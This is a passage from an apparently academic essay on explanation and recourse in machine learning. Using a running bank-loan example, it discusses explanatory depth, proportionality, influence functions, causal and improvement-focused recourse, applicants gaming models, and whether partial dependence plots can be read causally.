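Franklin-Hall (2014) objects in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that if more answers always make an explanation better, the most detailed description should be the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar objection to the philosopher Brad Weslake. A criminal's anger may explain a crime, but a description of every particle in the criminal's brain would include more of what the crime depended on, so the anger would always be the worse explanation by Hitchcock and Woodward's measure.

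Nobody has such a description of a criminal, but we have one of a learned model, which is the model itself. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) observes that a neural network's weights and activation functions account for everything it does, but that people can't understand its behaviour from them. A measure of depth that always ranked the full list of weights first would not help us choose an explanation.

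Weslake proposes measuring an explanation's depth by counting the possible systems it applies to, including physically impossible ones. Thermodynamics could be true of a gas whose particles obeyed laws unlike ours, so on his view it can explain a gas's behaviour more deeply than particle physics does. By the same reasoning, the bank's equation could be true of a clerk with a calculator, whereas a list of a neural network's weights couldn't. But this count still measures scope, and our applicant learns nothing more about what the refusal depended on by hearing that a clerk could follow the same rule.

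### The pigeon

Woodward gives the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When shown a scarlet card, it pecks. We could say that it pecked because the card was scarlet or because the card was red. "Red" seems better, since "scarlet" wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card. Philosophers use the term *proportionality* for the idea that a good explanation cites just enough of the cause to account for the effect.

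This gives us a reason to prefer "red" to a variable that only distinguishes scarlet from everything else, but it doesn't solve the problem of the complete description. A chart of the pigeon's response to each shade would correctly answer every question that "red" answers.

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality, as Woodward defined it, can't be used to choose between levels of detail. In one of her examples, a car takes a bend at 50 mph and crashes, as it would have at any speed over 30 mph. We can explain the crash with a variable whose values are "over 30" and "not over 30". But we can also use a variable whose only values are 50 and 20, and changing one of these to the other changes the outcome just as reliably. The second variable leaves out 40 mph, so we could rule it out by requiring a variable's values to cover every possibility.

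That requirement goes too far in the other direction. As Buijsman recounts, Franklin-Hall supposes that the pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or sent an electrical signal into its cerebellum. We could then say that it pecked because it was presented with "something stimulating", meaning any of these things, but this explanation would tell us almost nothing even though it covers every case.

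Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that interventionism can account for our preference for moderately abstract explanations, because they strike the right balance between generality and specificity. Buijsman uses a version of Blanchard's test for specificity, in which we keep the narrower cause as it actually was and vary everything else that the broader cause includes. If the predicted effect stays the same, the narrower cause is more specific.

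With a red card in front of the pigeon, adding or removing food changes neither the colour of the card nor the pecking. So "red" is more specific than "something stimulating". "Scarlet" isn't more specific than "red" in this sense, because we can't make the card crimson while keeping it scarlet. Buijsman prefers the more specific explanation or, when neither is more specific, the more abstract one. By this standard, "red" is a better explanation than either "something stimulating" or "scarlet".

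Woodward later answered, in 2021, that some details make no further difference once we have fixed a coarser variable. If the card is red, its exact shade has no effect on whether the pigeon pecks. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the colour category *screens off* the shade, so a complete description that includes the shade is longer but answers no more questions about pecking.

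The bank's score screens off income and savings in the same way. An income of 40 with savings of 10 and an income of 30 with savings of 13 both give a score of 44, and the bank refuses both applicants. Income alone doesn't screen off savings, so an explanation that mentions only income leaves out a factor that affects the decision.

"Something stimulating" also screens off the card's colour, the food and the tickling, so Woodward needs another reason to reject it. He can say that these causes can vary independently and should therefore have separate variables, whereas scarlet and crimson are alternative values of the same variable.

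### The shovel

Buijsman applies these ideas to the classifier that mistook a dragonfly on a yellow shovel for a banana. We could say it answered "banana" because a particular set of pixels was yellow, because the shovel was yellow, or because the picture was mostly yellow. Buijsman prefers the last and most abstract explanation, since the classifier would presumably have made the same mistake if different pixels had been yellow.

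That is plausible, but the correct answers for red and blue shovels don't establish it, because recolouring the shovel also changes the dominant colour of the picture. A better test would be a blue shovel against a yellow background large enough to keep the picture mostly yellow.

If Buijsman is right about the classifier, his test for specificity seems to favour the wrong explanation. Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, 60 of them covered by the yellow shovel, and a classifier labels a picture "banana" whenever more than half its pixels are yellow. If we keep the colours of those 60 pixels and vary the other 40 in any way, the picture stays mostly yellow and is still labelled "banana". So the colours of the 60 pixels are more specific than "mostly yellow", and by Buijsman's ordering we should cite them.

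Screening off gives the right result here, because once we know how many pixels are yellow, it doesn't matter which ones they are. But pixels can vary independently, as food and tickling can. If independent causes always need separate variables, we can't combine the pixels into "mostly yellow" either.

None of these tests therefore handles both the pigeon and the shovel. The difference between the two cases seems to depend partly on what people can recognize. People can recognize a mostly yellow picture they have never seen and predict that the classifier will call it a banana, but they have to watch the pigeon before they can tell whether a new object will count as "something stimulating."

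### Rules that cover several models

Buijsman also claims that a rule covering several models is deeper than a rule covering only one. He gives the example of the classifier that used fingers to identify tench. Fingers and tench were strongly correlated in the training photographs, he explains, so relying on fingers was the easiest way to improve accuracy. The same explanation applies to a recruitment program for engineering jobs that automatically rejects women. To measure a rule's accuracy across models, Buijsman suggests averaging its squared error over a range of models and all their possible inputs.

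This seems to conflict with Hitchcock and Woodward's view of scope. We learn nothing more about what the fish classifier's output depends on by finding a similar fault in a recruitment program. In this respect, the recruitment program is like the second species with the same neural circuit.

However, Buijsman has a better argument. He asks how the classifier's output would have differed if the training set had been slightly different. Retraining on altered data produces a different function and so, strictly speaking, a different model. A rule that answers his question must therefore cover more than one model. The others are models we would have had instead of this one, so the rule still answers what-if questions about the fish classifier itself. Covering these alternatives adds depth, while covering the recruitment program only adds scope. Buijsman accepts that the models should be relevant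 to the one we want to explain but leaves the definition of relevance to later work. The distinction between alternatives to a model and other models could form part of that definition.

### Explaining a prediction by its training data

To make the fish classifier more reliable, Buijsman recommends including photographs of tench without fingers. The bank could do something similar with savings. Suppose that before it collected its records, it had tossed a coin for each borrower and put either 4 or nothing into their savings, without recording who got the money. These gifts have a variance of 4, the same as caution. Among borrowers with the same income, half of the variation in savings would then come from caution and half from luck. An extra 1 in savings would indicate only half as much extra caution as before, and the fitted model would be

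f = 0.8I + S.

The model gives savings a weight of 2 rather than 1 because nobody in its records received money at random. If they had, our applicant's prediction would be 32 + 10 = 42 instead of 44. This explanation satisfies Woodward's definition, and it explains both the equation and the prediction.

Retraining is an experiment, so it needs the usual precautions. If someone deletes every tench photograph that shows fingers, the classifier also trains on far fewer tench, which could by itself change its classifications. Replacing the deleted photographs with an equal number of tench photographs without fingers avoids this. Neural networks also usually start training from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different classifications. A fair comparison needs several runs on each dataset.

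Retraining a large model for every question would be very expensive. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. They start from the point where training has minimized the average loss. Removing one training record shifts that minimum slightly, and we can estimate the shift from the slope and curvature of the loss:

change in parameters ≈ H⁻¹g / n.

Here n is the number of records, g is the gradient of the removed record's loss with respect to the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. We can calculate the change in any prediction from the change in the parameters.

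A simple model shows how accurate the influence function's estimates are. Suppose the bank predicts that everyone will score the average of its past borrowers, and its five records are 30, 32, 34, 36 and 68. The average is 40. If we remove the 68, the average falls by 7 to 33, but the influence function estimates a fall of only 28/5 = 5.6. With 10,000 records, the estimate for removing one record would differ from the true change by only one part in 10,000. But if we remove half the records at once and add up their estimated influences, we get only half of the true change, however many records there are.

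This limitation is serious for the fish classifier because nearly all its photographs of tench show fingers. The change that would explain its reliance on them is therefore large, and the estimates are least reliable for large changes. In neural networks, training may also stop before it reaches a minimum, and H has far too many entries to calculate exactly. We should therefore treat an estimated influence as a prediction about retraining and check it by retraining at least a few times.

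Even accurate estimates of influence can leave the output unexplained. A list of the most influential photographs, like a saliency map over the training data, shows which photographs mattered but not what would have happened if they had been different. To find that out, someone has to look at the photographs, notice the fingers and test whether they affected the output.

### Social causes

Training data also have causes. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that we sometimes need *socio-structural explanations*, which trace a model's outputs to the institutions, norms and inequalities around it. They borrow an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes a thoughtful and original exam paper and gets the A. The quality of her paper doesn't fully explain her grade. We also need to mention the grading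 rule, because under it she wouldn't have got the A if someone else had written a better paper.

Smart and Kasirzadeh's main case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to allocate extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The algorithm used the cost of care as a measure of need, but care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An attribution might correctly show that past costs drove the scores, but it wouldn't show that costs were lower because Black patients had worse access to care.

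Here the socio-structural explanation answers what-if questions. The scores would have been different if the developers had trained the algorithm to predict illness instead of cost, or if Black and white patients had had equal access to care. The developers could have made only the first change, but both counterfactuals identify causes.

Smart and Kasirzadeh also imagine a hiring model that deducts 0.1 from a candidate's score for each year of a career gap. Among the candidates, 40% of women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, and 10% of men have gaps, averaging one year. If all these gaps count, they lower women's average score by 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 and men's by 0.01. We can then say how the averages would change if women and men shared childcare equally and had the same career gaps. This explains a difference between groups, but it may not explain why a particular woman scored lower than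 a particular man. He might have had ten years of leadership experience while she had seven.

Some of their other explanations are too vague to pass Woodward's test. One is that the model's bias reflects "decades of systemic exclusion" of women from leadership. This names a plausible cause, but it includes no generalization about how the scores would have differed without it. They also claim that such explanations let us address the fundamental causes of a model's outputs. Yet none of the four remedies they list for the hiring model changes who looks after the children: a cap on the credit for continuous experience, a new input for varied careers, 500 extra training profiles, and human review of some decisions.

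Hitchcock and Woodward treat tracing causes further back as a way to improve an explanation that is separate from depth. This seems right for social causes too. An account of unequal access to healthcare adds to the history behind a score, but it doesn't replace an account of how the algorithm calculates the score from past costs.

### Can we count the questions?

We can't count the what-if questions that a generalization answers, because even a small range of incomes contains infinitely many values. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) mentions comparing the sizes of the ranges, or the accuracy of the generalizations within them. But comparing ranges of different variables requires a common scale. Suppose one rule is correct for changes in income of up to 10 and another for changes in savings of up to 5. Measured in money, the first has the wider range. If we instead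 divide by the typical variation between borrowers, which earlier was 10 for income and 2.5 for savings, the second has the wider range, at 2 units compared with 1.

Buijsman's average error has a similar weakness, since it depends on which models and inputs we include. If we include only one model, that model's own equation always has an error of zero, so the complete description again counts as the deepest explanation unless we also require abstraction.

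We can still compare two explanations without counting if one answers every question that the other answers, and more. "Approve if 0.6I + 2S is at least 47" is deeper than both "with savings of 10, approve any income of 45 or more" and "with an income of 40, approve any savings of 11.5 or more". Neither narrower rule is deeper than the other, so this comparison gives at best a partial ranking.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) compares many proposed measures of explanation on idealized systems for which people already agree on a good high-level explanation. This is a sensible way to expose bad measures, but people usually have no such agreement about a new neural network.

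### The purpose of the explanation

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) argues that we can't judge explanations just by how many causes they identify or how many why-questions they answer. Which causes are relevant depends on the contrast the asker has in mind. Someone who asks why a classifier labels an image as it does might want to know which features mattered or how the labels were distributed in the training data, and each answer identifies a different place to intervene.

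Yao distinguishes four types of explanation, each with its own standard of success. *Diagnostic* explanations expose a model's inner mechanisms, and *explications* make its outputs understandable to people. *Expectation* explanations give stable generalizations about its behaviour, and *role* explanations justify using it in a particular social setting. A programmer repairing the fish classifier and an applicant contesting a refusal may therefore need different explanations, and neither explanation has to be deeper than the other.

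The same is true outside machine learning. Some philosophers hold that the individual carcinogens in smoke explain lung cancer more deeply than smoking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each carcinogen accounts for only a small share of cases, and that doctors who want to prevent the disease tell people to stop smoking. A chemist designing a filter, however, would need to know about the carcinogens.

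On the common view, an explanation must describe what the outcome depends on, chiefly its causes, as well as serve a purpose. Otherwise, any useful remark might count as an explanation, a worry that *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) discusses about theories that treat explanation as a kind of communication. Telling someone that you walked in the park today isn't normally an explanation, but it can be one if they want to know why your shoes are muddy.

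An explanation's purpose can determine which outcome we want to explain, which alternative we compare it with and how much detail we can use, but not which causes affected the outcome. The bank may have good reasons to tell Alex about his income, since he might be able to change it. But if the model also used his race, it would be false to say that it didn't, whatever the explanation's purpose.

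## Advice that changes the prediction and advice that changes the outcome

An applicant refused by a bank may care less about the reason than about what to do next. Researchers call advice on how to obtain a better decision from a model *recourse*. The obvious source of such advice is a counterfactual example. If a higher income would have turned the refusal into an approval, the advice would be to earn more. But the example only describes a change to what is entered on the form, and the applicant has to change their actual circumstances.

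Suppose the bank now requires a score of 50 instead of 47. Our applicant still has an income of 40, savings of 10 and a score of 44. If we change one number on the form at a time, the score reaches 50 when income rises by 10 or savings rise by 3. The table shows what happens if the applicant actually makes either change. We assume that people save a fifth of their income plus an amount that depends on their caution, and that savings don't affect repayment.

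| Action | Income | Savings | Prediction | Repayment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 44 | 44 |
| Earn 10 more | 50 | 12 | 54 | 54 |
| Earn 6 more | 46 | 11.2 | 50 | 50 |
| Earn 6 more and spend it all | 46 | 10 | 47.6 | 50 |
| Add a gift of 3 to savings | 40 | 13 | 50 | 44 |

Both counterfactual examples were correct about the model. But an applicant who earns 10 more does more than necessary. A rise of 6 would have been enough, because higher pay also increases savings. An applicant who adds 3 to savings gets the loan but is no more likely to repay it than before.

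### Recourse through interventions

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice should recommend actions, not target values on a form. Their method uses a causal model of the inputs to work out the result of an action in three steps:

1. Infer the person's unmeasured factors from their actual data. Our applicant has saved 10, which is 2 more than a fifth of their income, so their caution is 2.
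2. Set the chosen variable to its new value, for example an income of 46.
3. Compute the consequences, leaving the unmeasured factors as they were. Savings become 9.2 + 2 = 11.2, and the prediction becomes 27.6 + 22.4 = 50.

The method compares all feasible actions in this way and recommends the one that leads to approval with the least effort. We can measure effort as we measured the distance between applications, dividing changes in income by 10 and changes in savings by 2.5. The income rise of 6 then requires an effort of 0.6, and the gift requires 1.2. A search for the closest altered form would have recommended the income rise of 10, which requires an effort of 1.

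Ignoring the consequences of an action can also produce advice that doesn't work. In another case from Karimi and colleagues, a counterfactual example suggests that farmers would get a better rice harvest from a higher field. But the air cools by about one degree for every 100 m of height, and the cold may cancel the benefit. They prove that, in general, changing just the inputs named in a counterfactual example will produce the intended result only if those inputs don't affect any others.

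The researchers tested their method on German credit records. A model had classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 as a risky customer. The usual method's advice was to wait six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. For 50 such customers, the usual advice took on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another. Their method was almost certain to do better in this comparison, because it picks the action that takes the least effort among all those that succeed in the assumed causal model. The researchers had estimated the causal model's equations by regression, and no customer tried the advice.

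A program also needs information about what people can do. Nobody can change their race, and people can change their credit score only by changing other things. A gift is only a soft intervention on savings, because the applicant keeps saving as usual. A new job may change both income and length of employment, so the advice "earn 6 more" could have one effect if the applicant changes jobs and another if they work overtime.

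### When the equations are unknown

The three steps require exact equations, which a bank rarely has. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that, unless the action affects no other input, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, however much data they collect. Their proof uses two causal models that predict the same results for all observations and experiments but different outcomes for individuals.

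We can build a similar case for the bank. Suppose that half the people who earn 40 have savings of 10 and half have 12, while half the people who earn 46 have 11 and half have 13. In one world, a pay rise from 40 to 46 raises savings from 10 to 11 and from 12 to 13. In another, it raises savings from 10 to 13 and lowers them from 12 to 11. An experiment that assigns the two incomes at random would produce the same distribution of savings in both worlds. But after the pay rise, our applicant's prediction would be 49.6 in the first world and 53.6 in the second.

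The proof is about what would have happened to a person if their income had been different all along, whereas advice is about what will happen to them next. The bank could learn more about what will happen next by following the same people before and after a pay rise. This would distinguish the two worlds, provided that people's unmeasured traits stayed the same.

Karimi and colleagues offer two approximate methods, both of which still require the causal graph. The first assumes that each variable is an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. It averages over the functions that fit the data to get a range of possible results for each action. It then recommends the action that takes the least effort among those whose expected score exceeds the threshold by a safety margin, which grows with the uncertainty of the results.

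The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on similar people, meaning those who share the person's values for every variable the action can't affect. In the lending example, a pay rise affects savings too, so everybody counts as similar. The average person with income I has savings of 0.2I + 2 and a prediction of I + 4, so the method's advice to every refused applicant who earns 40 is to earn 6 more.

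This is right for our applicant, whose caution is average. But someone with an income of 40 and savings of 8 has a caution of 0. If their income rose by 6, their savings would be 9.2 and their prediction 46, so the bank would refuse them again. Adding a safety margin of one standard deviation, here 4 points, would raise the recommended increase to 10, which is enough for this person but more than our applicant needs.

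### Improvement and gaming

The advice in both papers is meant to change the prediction. If our applicant can add 1 to savings as easily as to income, the gift of 3 takes less effort than the pay rise of 6, so causal recourse will recommend the gift.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a favourable prediction, from *improvement*, a favourable outcome in the world. Acceptance without improvement is *gaming*. In the paper's example, a hospital admits visitors who have no recent test only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. The model relies on symptoms, so the easiest way to get in is to take cough drops, which don't treat the infection.

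Improvement-focused recourse instead recommends the least burdensome action that makes the outcome itself favourable with at least a chosen probability. It recommends that the hospital visitor get vaccinated and that our applicant earn 6 more. With the correct causal model, it never recommends the gift, because an action can improve the outcome only by changing one of its causes.

The applicant still needs the bank to recognize the improvement. König and colleagues prove that it usually will if its predictions stay accurate after people act. Suppose an action leads to improvement with probability γ, and the bank approves anyone whose predicted probability of a good outcome is above t. Then

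probability of approval ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

For γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, accurate predictions must average 0.95 after the action. Predictions are at most 0.5 for the applicants the bank refuses and at most 1 for those it approves, so the average can reach 0.95 only if the bank approves at least 90% of all applicants.

They compared the methods on simulated people in four settings, with ten runs per setting and 200 people per run. In one setting, a model predicts whether programmers are highly skilled from their degree, experience and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Another setting is a more detailed version of the Covid example. The table gives the results when the two causal methods know the true equations and aim for a 95% chance of success. The refitted models are other models that were trained on the same data and predict about equally well.

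| Setting and method | Improved | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers: counterfactual examples | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programmers: causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers: improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid: counterfactual examples | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid: causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
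| Covid: improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

Counterfactual examples and causal recourse told programmers to polish their GitHub profiles. Improvement-focused recourse told them to get a degree or gain experience, which took about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse by the researchers' chosen measure. In a third setting, every input was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could game the model. Even there, only 41% of people improved by following counterfactual examples and 49% by following causal recourse, compared with 95% for improvement-focused recourse. The first two methods did worse because they aim only to get the predicted probability past 50%.

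The high scores for improvement-focused recourse are unsurprising, since the researchers gave it the true causal model and designed it to target improvement. The other methods' complete failure where gaming was easy is more striking. In the Covid setting, refitted models accepted almost everyone who followed advice that games the original model, so König and colleagues' conclusion that refitted models are unlikely to accept such people is too strong.

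A refused applicant might still prefer to game the model because it is easier. König and colleagues reply that a bank that promises to approve applicants who game the model commits itself to misclassifying people, and that without such a promise applicants may waste their effort. They accept that gaming may be justified if the model does something morally questionable.

### What the applicant must leave alone

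Even the right action can fail if the applicant also does something else. If our applicant earns 6 more and spends it all, savings stay at 10 and the prediction rises only to 47.6. The bank refuses the loan, although the repayment score is now 50.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, adds a requirement to Woodward's account that deals with such cases. An explanation intended to guide action must also identify which variables people should not manipulate. In his example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings is more than 225,000. Savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. People with savings above a million rent a safety deposit box, so everyone in the bank's records who has a box gets a loan. A model could learn this link between boxes and loans, but advising an applicant to rent a box would be absurd.

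Beckers distinguishes three ways in which a condition can be sufficient for an outcome:

- It is *weakly sufficient* if bringing it about produces the outcome as long as nobody intervenes on anything else. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are weakly sufficient for the loan, because they lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000.
- It is *directly sufficient* if it produces the outcome whatever happens to the other variables. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, since five times this amount is already more than 225,000.
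- It is *strongly sufficient* if it produces the outcome as long as nobody intervenes on certain listed variables, which carry its effect. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 are strongly sufficient if the list includes savings.

An applicant who hears only that their income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of their savings, which would bring the total down to 150,000 and lead the bank to refuse the loan. The third kind of explanation prevents this by including a warning about savings. To follow the warning, our applicant should earn 6 more and go on saving as usual. Holding savings at exactly 10 would itself be an intervention, and it would lead to a refusal.

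This requirement doesn't rule out gaming. In Beckers's example, the outcome is the bank's decision. The gift of 3 is good advice if our applicant wants only a favourable decision, but bad advice if the goal is better repayment. Woodward's definition doesn't determine which goal to choose, because it applies only once we have said what we want to explain.

### When the bank retrains

Advice can also change the model it is based on. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people follow the same advice and the model's owner retrains the model on their data.

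Suppose every refused applicant adds just enough to their savings to reach a score of 50. The bank's new records will contain many people whom the old model scores at exactly 50 but who repay less well than that score predicts. The best prediction for anyone with such an application is now below 50, so a bank that retrains a sufficiently flexible model will refuse them all. If the applicants instead earn more and save as usual, the equation Y = 0.6I + 2S still holds for all of them, and retraining does not change the model.

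König and colleagues prove that, without hidden common causes, advice can become invalid in this way for only two reasons. One is that the advice is to change an effect of the outcome, such as a GitHub profile that reflects a programmer's skill. The other is that the original decision, or the choice of advice, depended on such an effect.

Even advice to change a real cause can fail for the second reason. In one of their examples, half of all job applicants have a degree, and 55% of these are qualified, so the employer accepts everyone with a degree. Applicants without one are qualified only if their autonomy, an unmeasured trait spread evenly between 0 and 1, is above 0.55. The employer can tell from their GitHub activity which of them are qualified, and rejects the rest. Getting a degree lowers the autonomy threshold to 0.45. If all the rejected applicants get degrees, only those between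 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, which is about 18% of them. If these new graduates make up a fifth of the retraining data, only 43% of the degree holders in it are qualified, and the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one all along.

This example is unusual, and König and colleagues show that advice to change causes stays valid under several common kinds of equation. They also simulated responses to advice in five artificial settings and in one based on real college admissions data, where a model predicts students' first-year grades. They then retrained the models on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, retraining reduced the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual examples or causal recourse. In all six settings, the rate stayed the same for people who had followed improvement-focused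 recourse. They had designed the settings so that gaming the model was easier than improving, so the results show how much harm such advice can do, but not how often it does so in practice.

The bank could prevent gaming by predicting from income alone, but its predictions would then typically be wrong by about 4 points. For example, someone with an income of 42 and a caution of 5 has a repayment score of 52, but the new model, f = I + 4, would predict 46, and the bank would refuse them.

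### The missing causal model

This advice requires a causal model, but König and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that such models are rarely available and that it is difficult to test for hidden common causes. If the bank overlooks a common cause such as caution, it may mistake its prediction equation for the causal one and conclude that a gift of 3 raises the repayment score to 50. Improvement-focused recourse could then wrongly recommend the gift as a way to improve repayment.

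In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi and colleagues reply that this criticism applies to any method that recommends actions in the real world. People who take advice from counterfactual examples also make causal assumptions, namely that the inputs don't affect each other or that applicants can hold the other inputs fixed without effort or expense. Karimi argued in 2026 that the main barrier to agreement about explanations is that researchers almost completely neglect the search for the true causal model.

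The first reply is correct, but it doesn't give the bank a causal model. The second understates the difficulty, because the bank may never learn from its existing records whether gifts affect repayment. König and colleagues suggest stating advice as a probability for a group, such as that among people with the same postcode, vaccination leads to admission with at least a certain probability. This is more honest than a promise, but the probability is only as reliable as the causal graph used to calculate it.

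### Advice is no substitute for an explanation

Alex suspects that the bank's model used his race, and he wants to contest the decision. From improvement-focused advice, he would learn how to become a more reliable borrower, but he might learn nothing about how the model reached its decision.

König and colleagues agree that contesting a decision and seeking recourse require different explanations. An explanation for contesting should be faithful to the model and fairly complete, whereas advice on recourse should be selective and faithful to the world. They imagine someone refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated may be excellent, but it hides the person's grounds for complaint. König and colleagues would therefore also tell this person that the model would have predicted a lower risk for a different country of origin.

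Advice can also hide simple mistakes. If our applicant earns 50 but a clerk typed 40, the advice to earn 6 more sends them looking for a better job. Telling them that the model would have approved an income of 50 reveals the error, since they already earn that much.

The bank may therefore have to tell the applicant two things: it would have approved a form showing an income of 50 and unchanged savings, and earning 46 will be enough for approval if the applicant saves as usual. Both are true, but they will seem contradictory unless the bank explains that the first is about changing the income on the form and the second is about actually earning more.

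## Inferring causes in the world from a model

To give sound advice, the bank needs a causal model of its borrowers, but it only has a learned model that predicts their repayment. Scientists who want to understand patients or genes are often in the same position. They train a network on the relevant data and get one that predicts well for reasons nobody can state. They would like to explain the patients or genes by explaining the network.

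### Link uncertainty

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people overstate how much the opacity of such networks limits understanding. She thinks the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target system.

She starts from a simple model by Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of actor occupy a grid, and each actor wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind. If fewer are, it moves to the closest empty square. After several rounds the grid is segregated. This shows how a city *could* become segregated. To explain why an actual city is segregated, we also need evidence that people there move house for this reason, and researchers found limited evidence of this only many years later. Whether someone runs the model on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard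 makes no difference to either explanation.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles in photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so link uncertainty is low, and the network can help to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records. It is surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors screen for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. It gives researchers hypotheses about disease but doesn't explain why anyone falls ill.
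- The third was shown photographs of two people from dating websites, one gay and one straight, and had to tell which was which. With five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

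Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the differences in understanding must come from the link.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless. Räz and Beisbart replied in 2022 that Sullivan's claim fails if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, and Buijsman agrees in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*. A doctor who knows that the melanoma network is reliable can tell a patient that a mole is probably dangerous. But the doctor can't say which features of the mole are worrying without relying on dermatology or finding out what the network responded to.

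Opacity can also make link uncertainty harder to reduce. We can't test whether the features behind Deep Patient's predictions cause disease until we know what those features are. Sullivan partly allows for this, since she requires some high-level knowledge of how a model works and thinks that tools like saliency maps can supply it. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she goes further and argues that when a mistaken conclusion carries greater risks, we should demand more transparency as well as more outside evidence.

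Schelling's model at least includes a proposed cause of segregation, but the bank's equation includes none for repayment, so it seems more comparable to a phenomenological model, which describes how quantities vary together without specifying what produces the pattern. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) discusses learned models as phenomenological models.

PkANN, a network used in cosmology, shows what a good link can achieve. It was trained on many runs of a physics-based simulation, and it predicts the large-scale distribution of matter in the universe to within 1% of the simulation's results. The philosopher Meskhidze argues that it can help explain why our universe has the distribution it has. Buijsman replies that the physics provides the explanation, because the network offers no generalization of the kind Woodward requires. This seems too strict. Researchers set the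 simulation's cosmological parameters themselves, so no hidden common cause can connect the parameters with the result. Within the range of the simulations, the network can therefore predict what the distribution would have been if the parameters had been different. This is a generalization, although nobody can read it, and it is no more accurate than the simulation.

### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

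The bank's records are not like that, because borrowers' savings were never set by a researcher. A common way to look for effects in such data is a *partial dependence plot*, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To find its height at an income of 40, we enter 40 as the income of every borrower in the records, leave their other inputs alone and average the predictions. If x is a value of the chosen input and c stands for the other inputs,

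PD(x) = Σ f(x, c) P(c),

where the sum is over all values of c.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that Pearl had published the same formula in 1993 as a way to calculate the effect of an intervention from observational data. The plot shows this effect if three conditions hold:

1. None of the other inputs is an effect of the chosen one. Intervening on x then leaves them as they were, so P(c | do(x)) = P(c).
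2. The other inputs block every *back-door path*, meaning every route in the causal graph that connects the chosen input to the outcome and starts with an arrow into that input. Among people with the same c, it then makes no difference whether we observe x or set it, so E[Y | do(x), c] = E[Y | x, c].
3. The model is accurate, so f(x, c) = E[Y | x, c].

Substituting these equations gives

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ E[Y | do(x), c] P(c | do(x)) = Σ f(x, c) P(c) = PD(x).

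The barometer meets the conditions if the records include the air pressure. A model given both the pressure and the dial reading predicts a storm with probability 90% when the pressure is low and 10% when it is normal, whatever the dial reads. Low pressure occurs on 20% of days, so the plot for the dial has a height of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26% at both readings, which is also the probability of a storm when someone sets the needle by hand. If the records leave out the pressure, the plot rises from 12% at the normal reading to 65% at the low reading, although moving the needle still has no effect on the probability of a storm.

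The bank's average borrower has an income of 30 and savings of 8. The plot for income is therefore 0.6x + 2 × 8 = 0.6x + 16, and the plot for savings is 0.6 × 30 + 2x = 18 + 2x. The slopes are 0.6 and 2, whereas the true effects on repayment are 1 and 0. The income plot is wrong because savings are an effect of income. The savings plot is wrong because caution affects both savings and repayment, and including income does not block that path. For any model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, the plot returns that contribution, so here the bank can't learn anything from it that wasn't already in the equation.

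When some inputs are effects of the chosen one, Zhao and Hastie suggest using an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate curve for each person. These curves can show the chosen input's direct effect, with the intermediate variables held fixed, but only if the back-door paths are blocked. In the bank example, every borrower's curve has a slope of 0.6, although raising someone's income while holding their savings fixed would improve repayment by 1.

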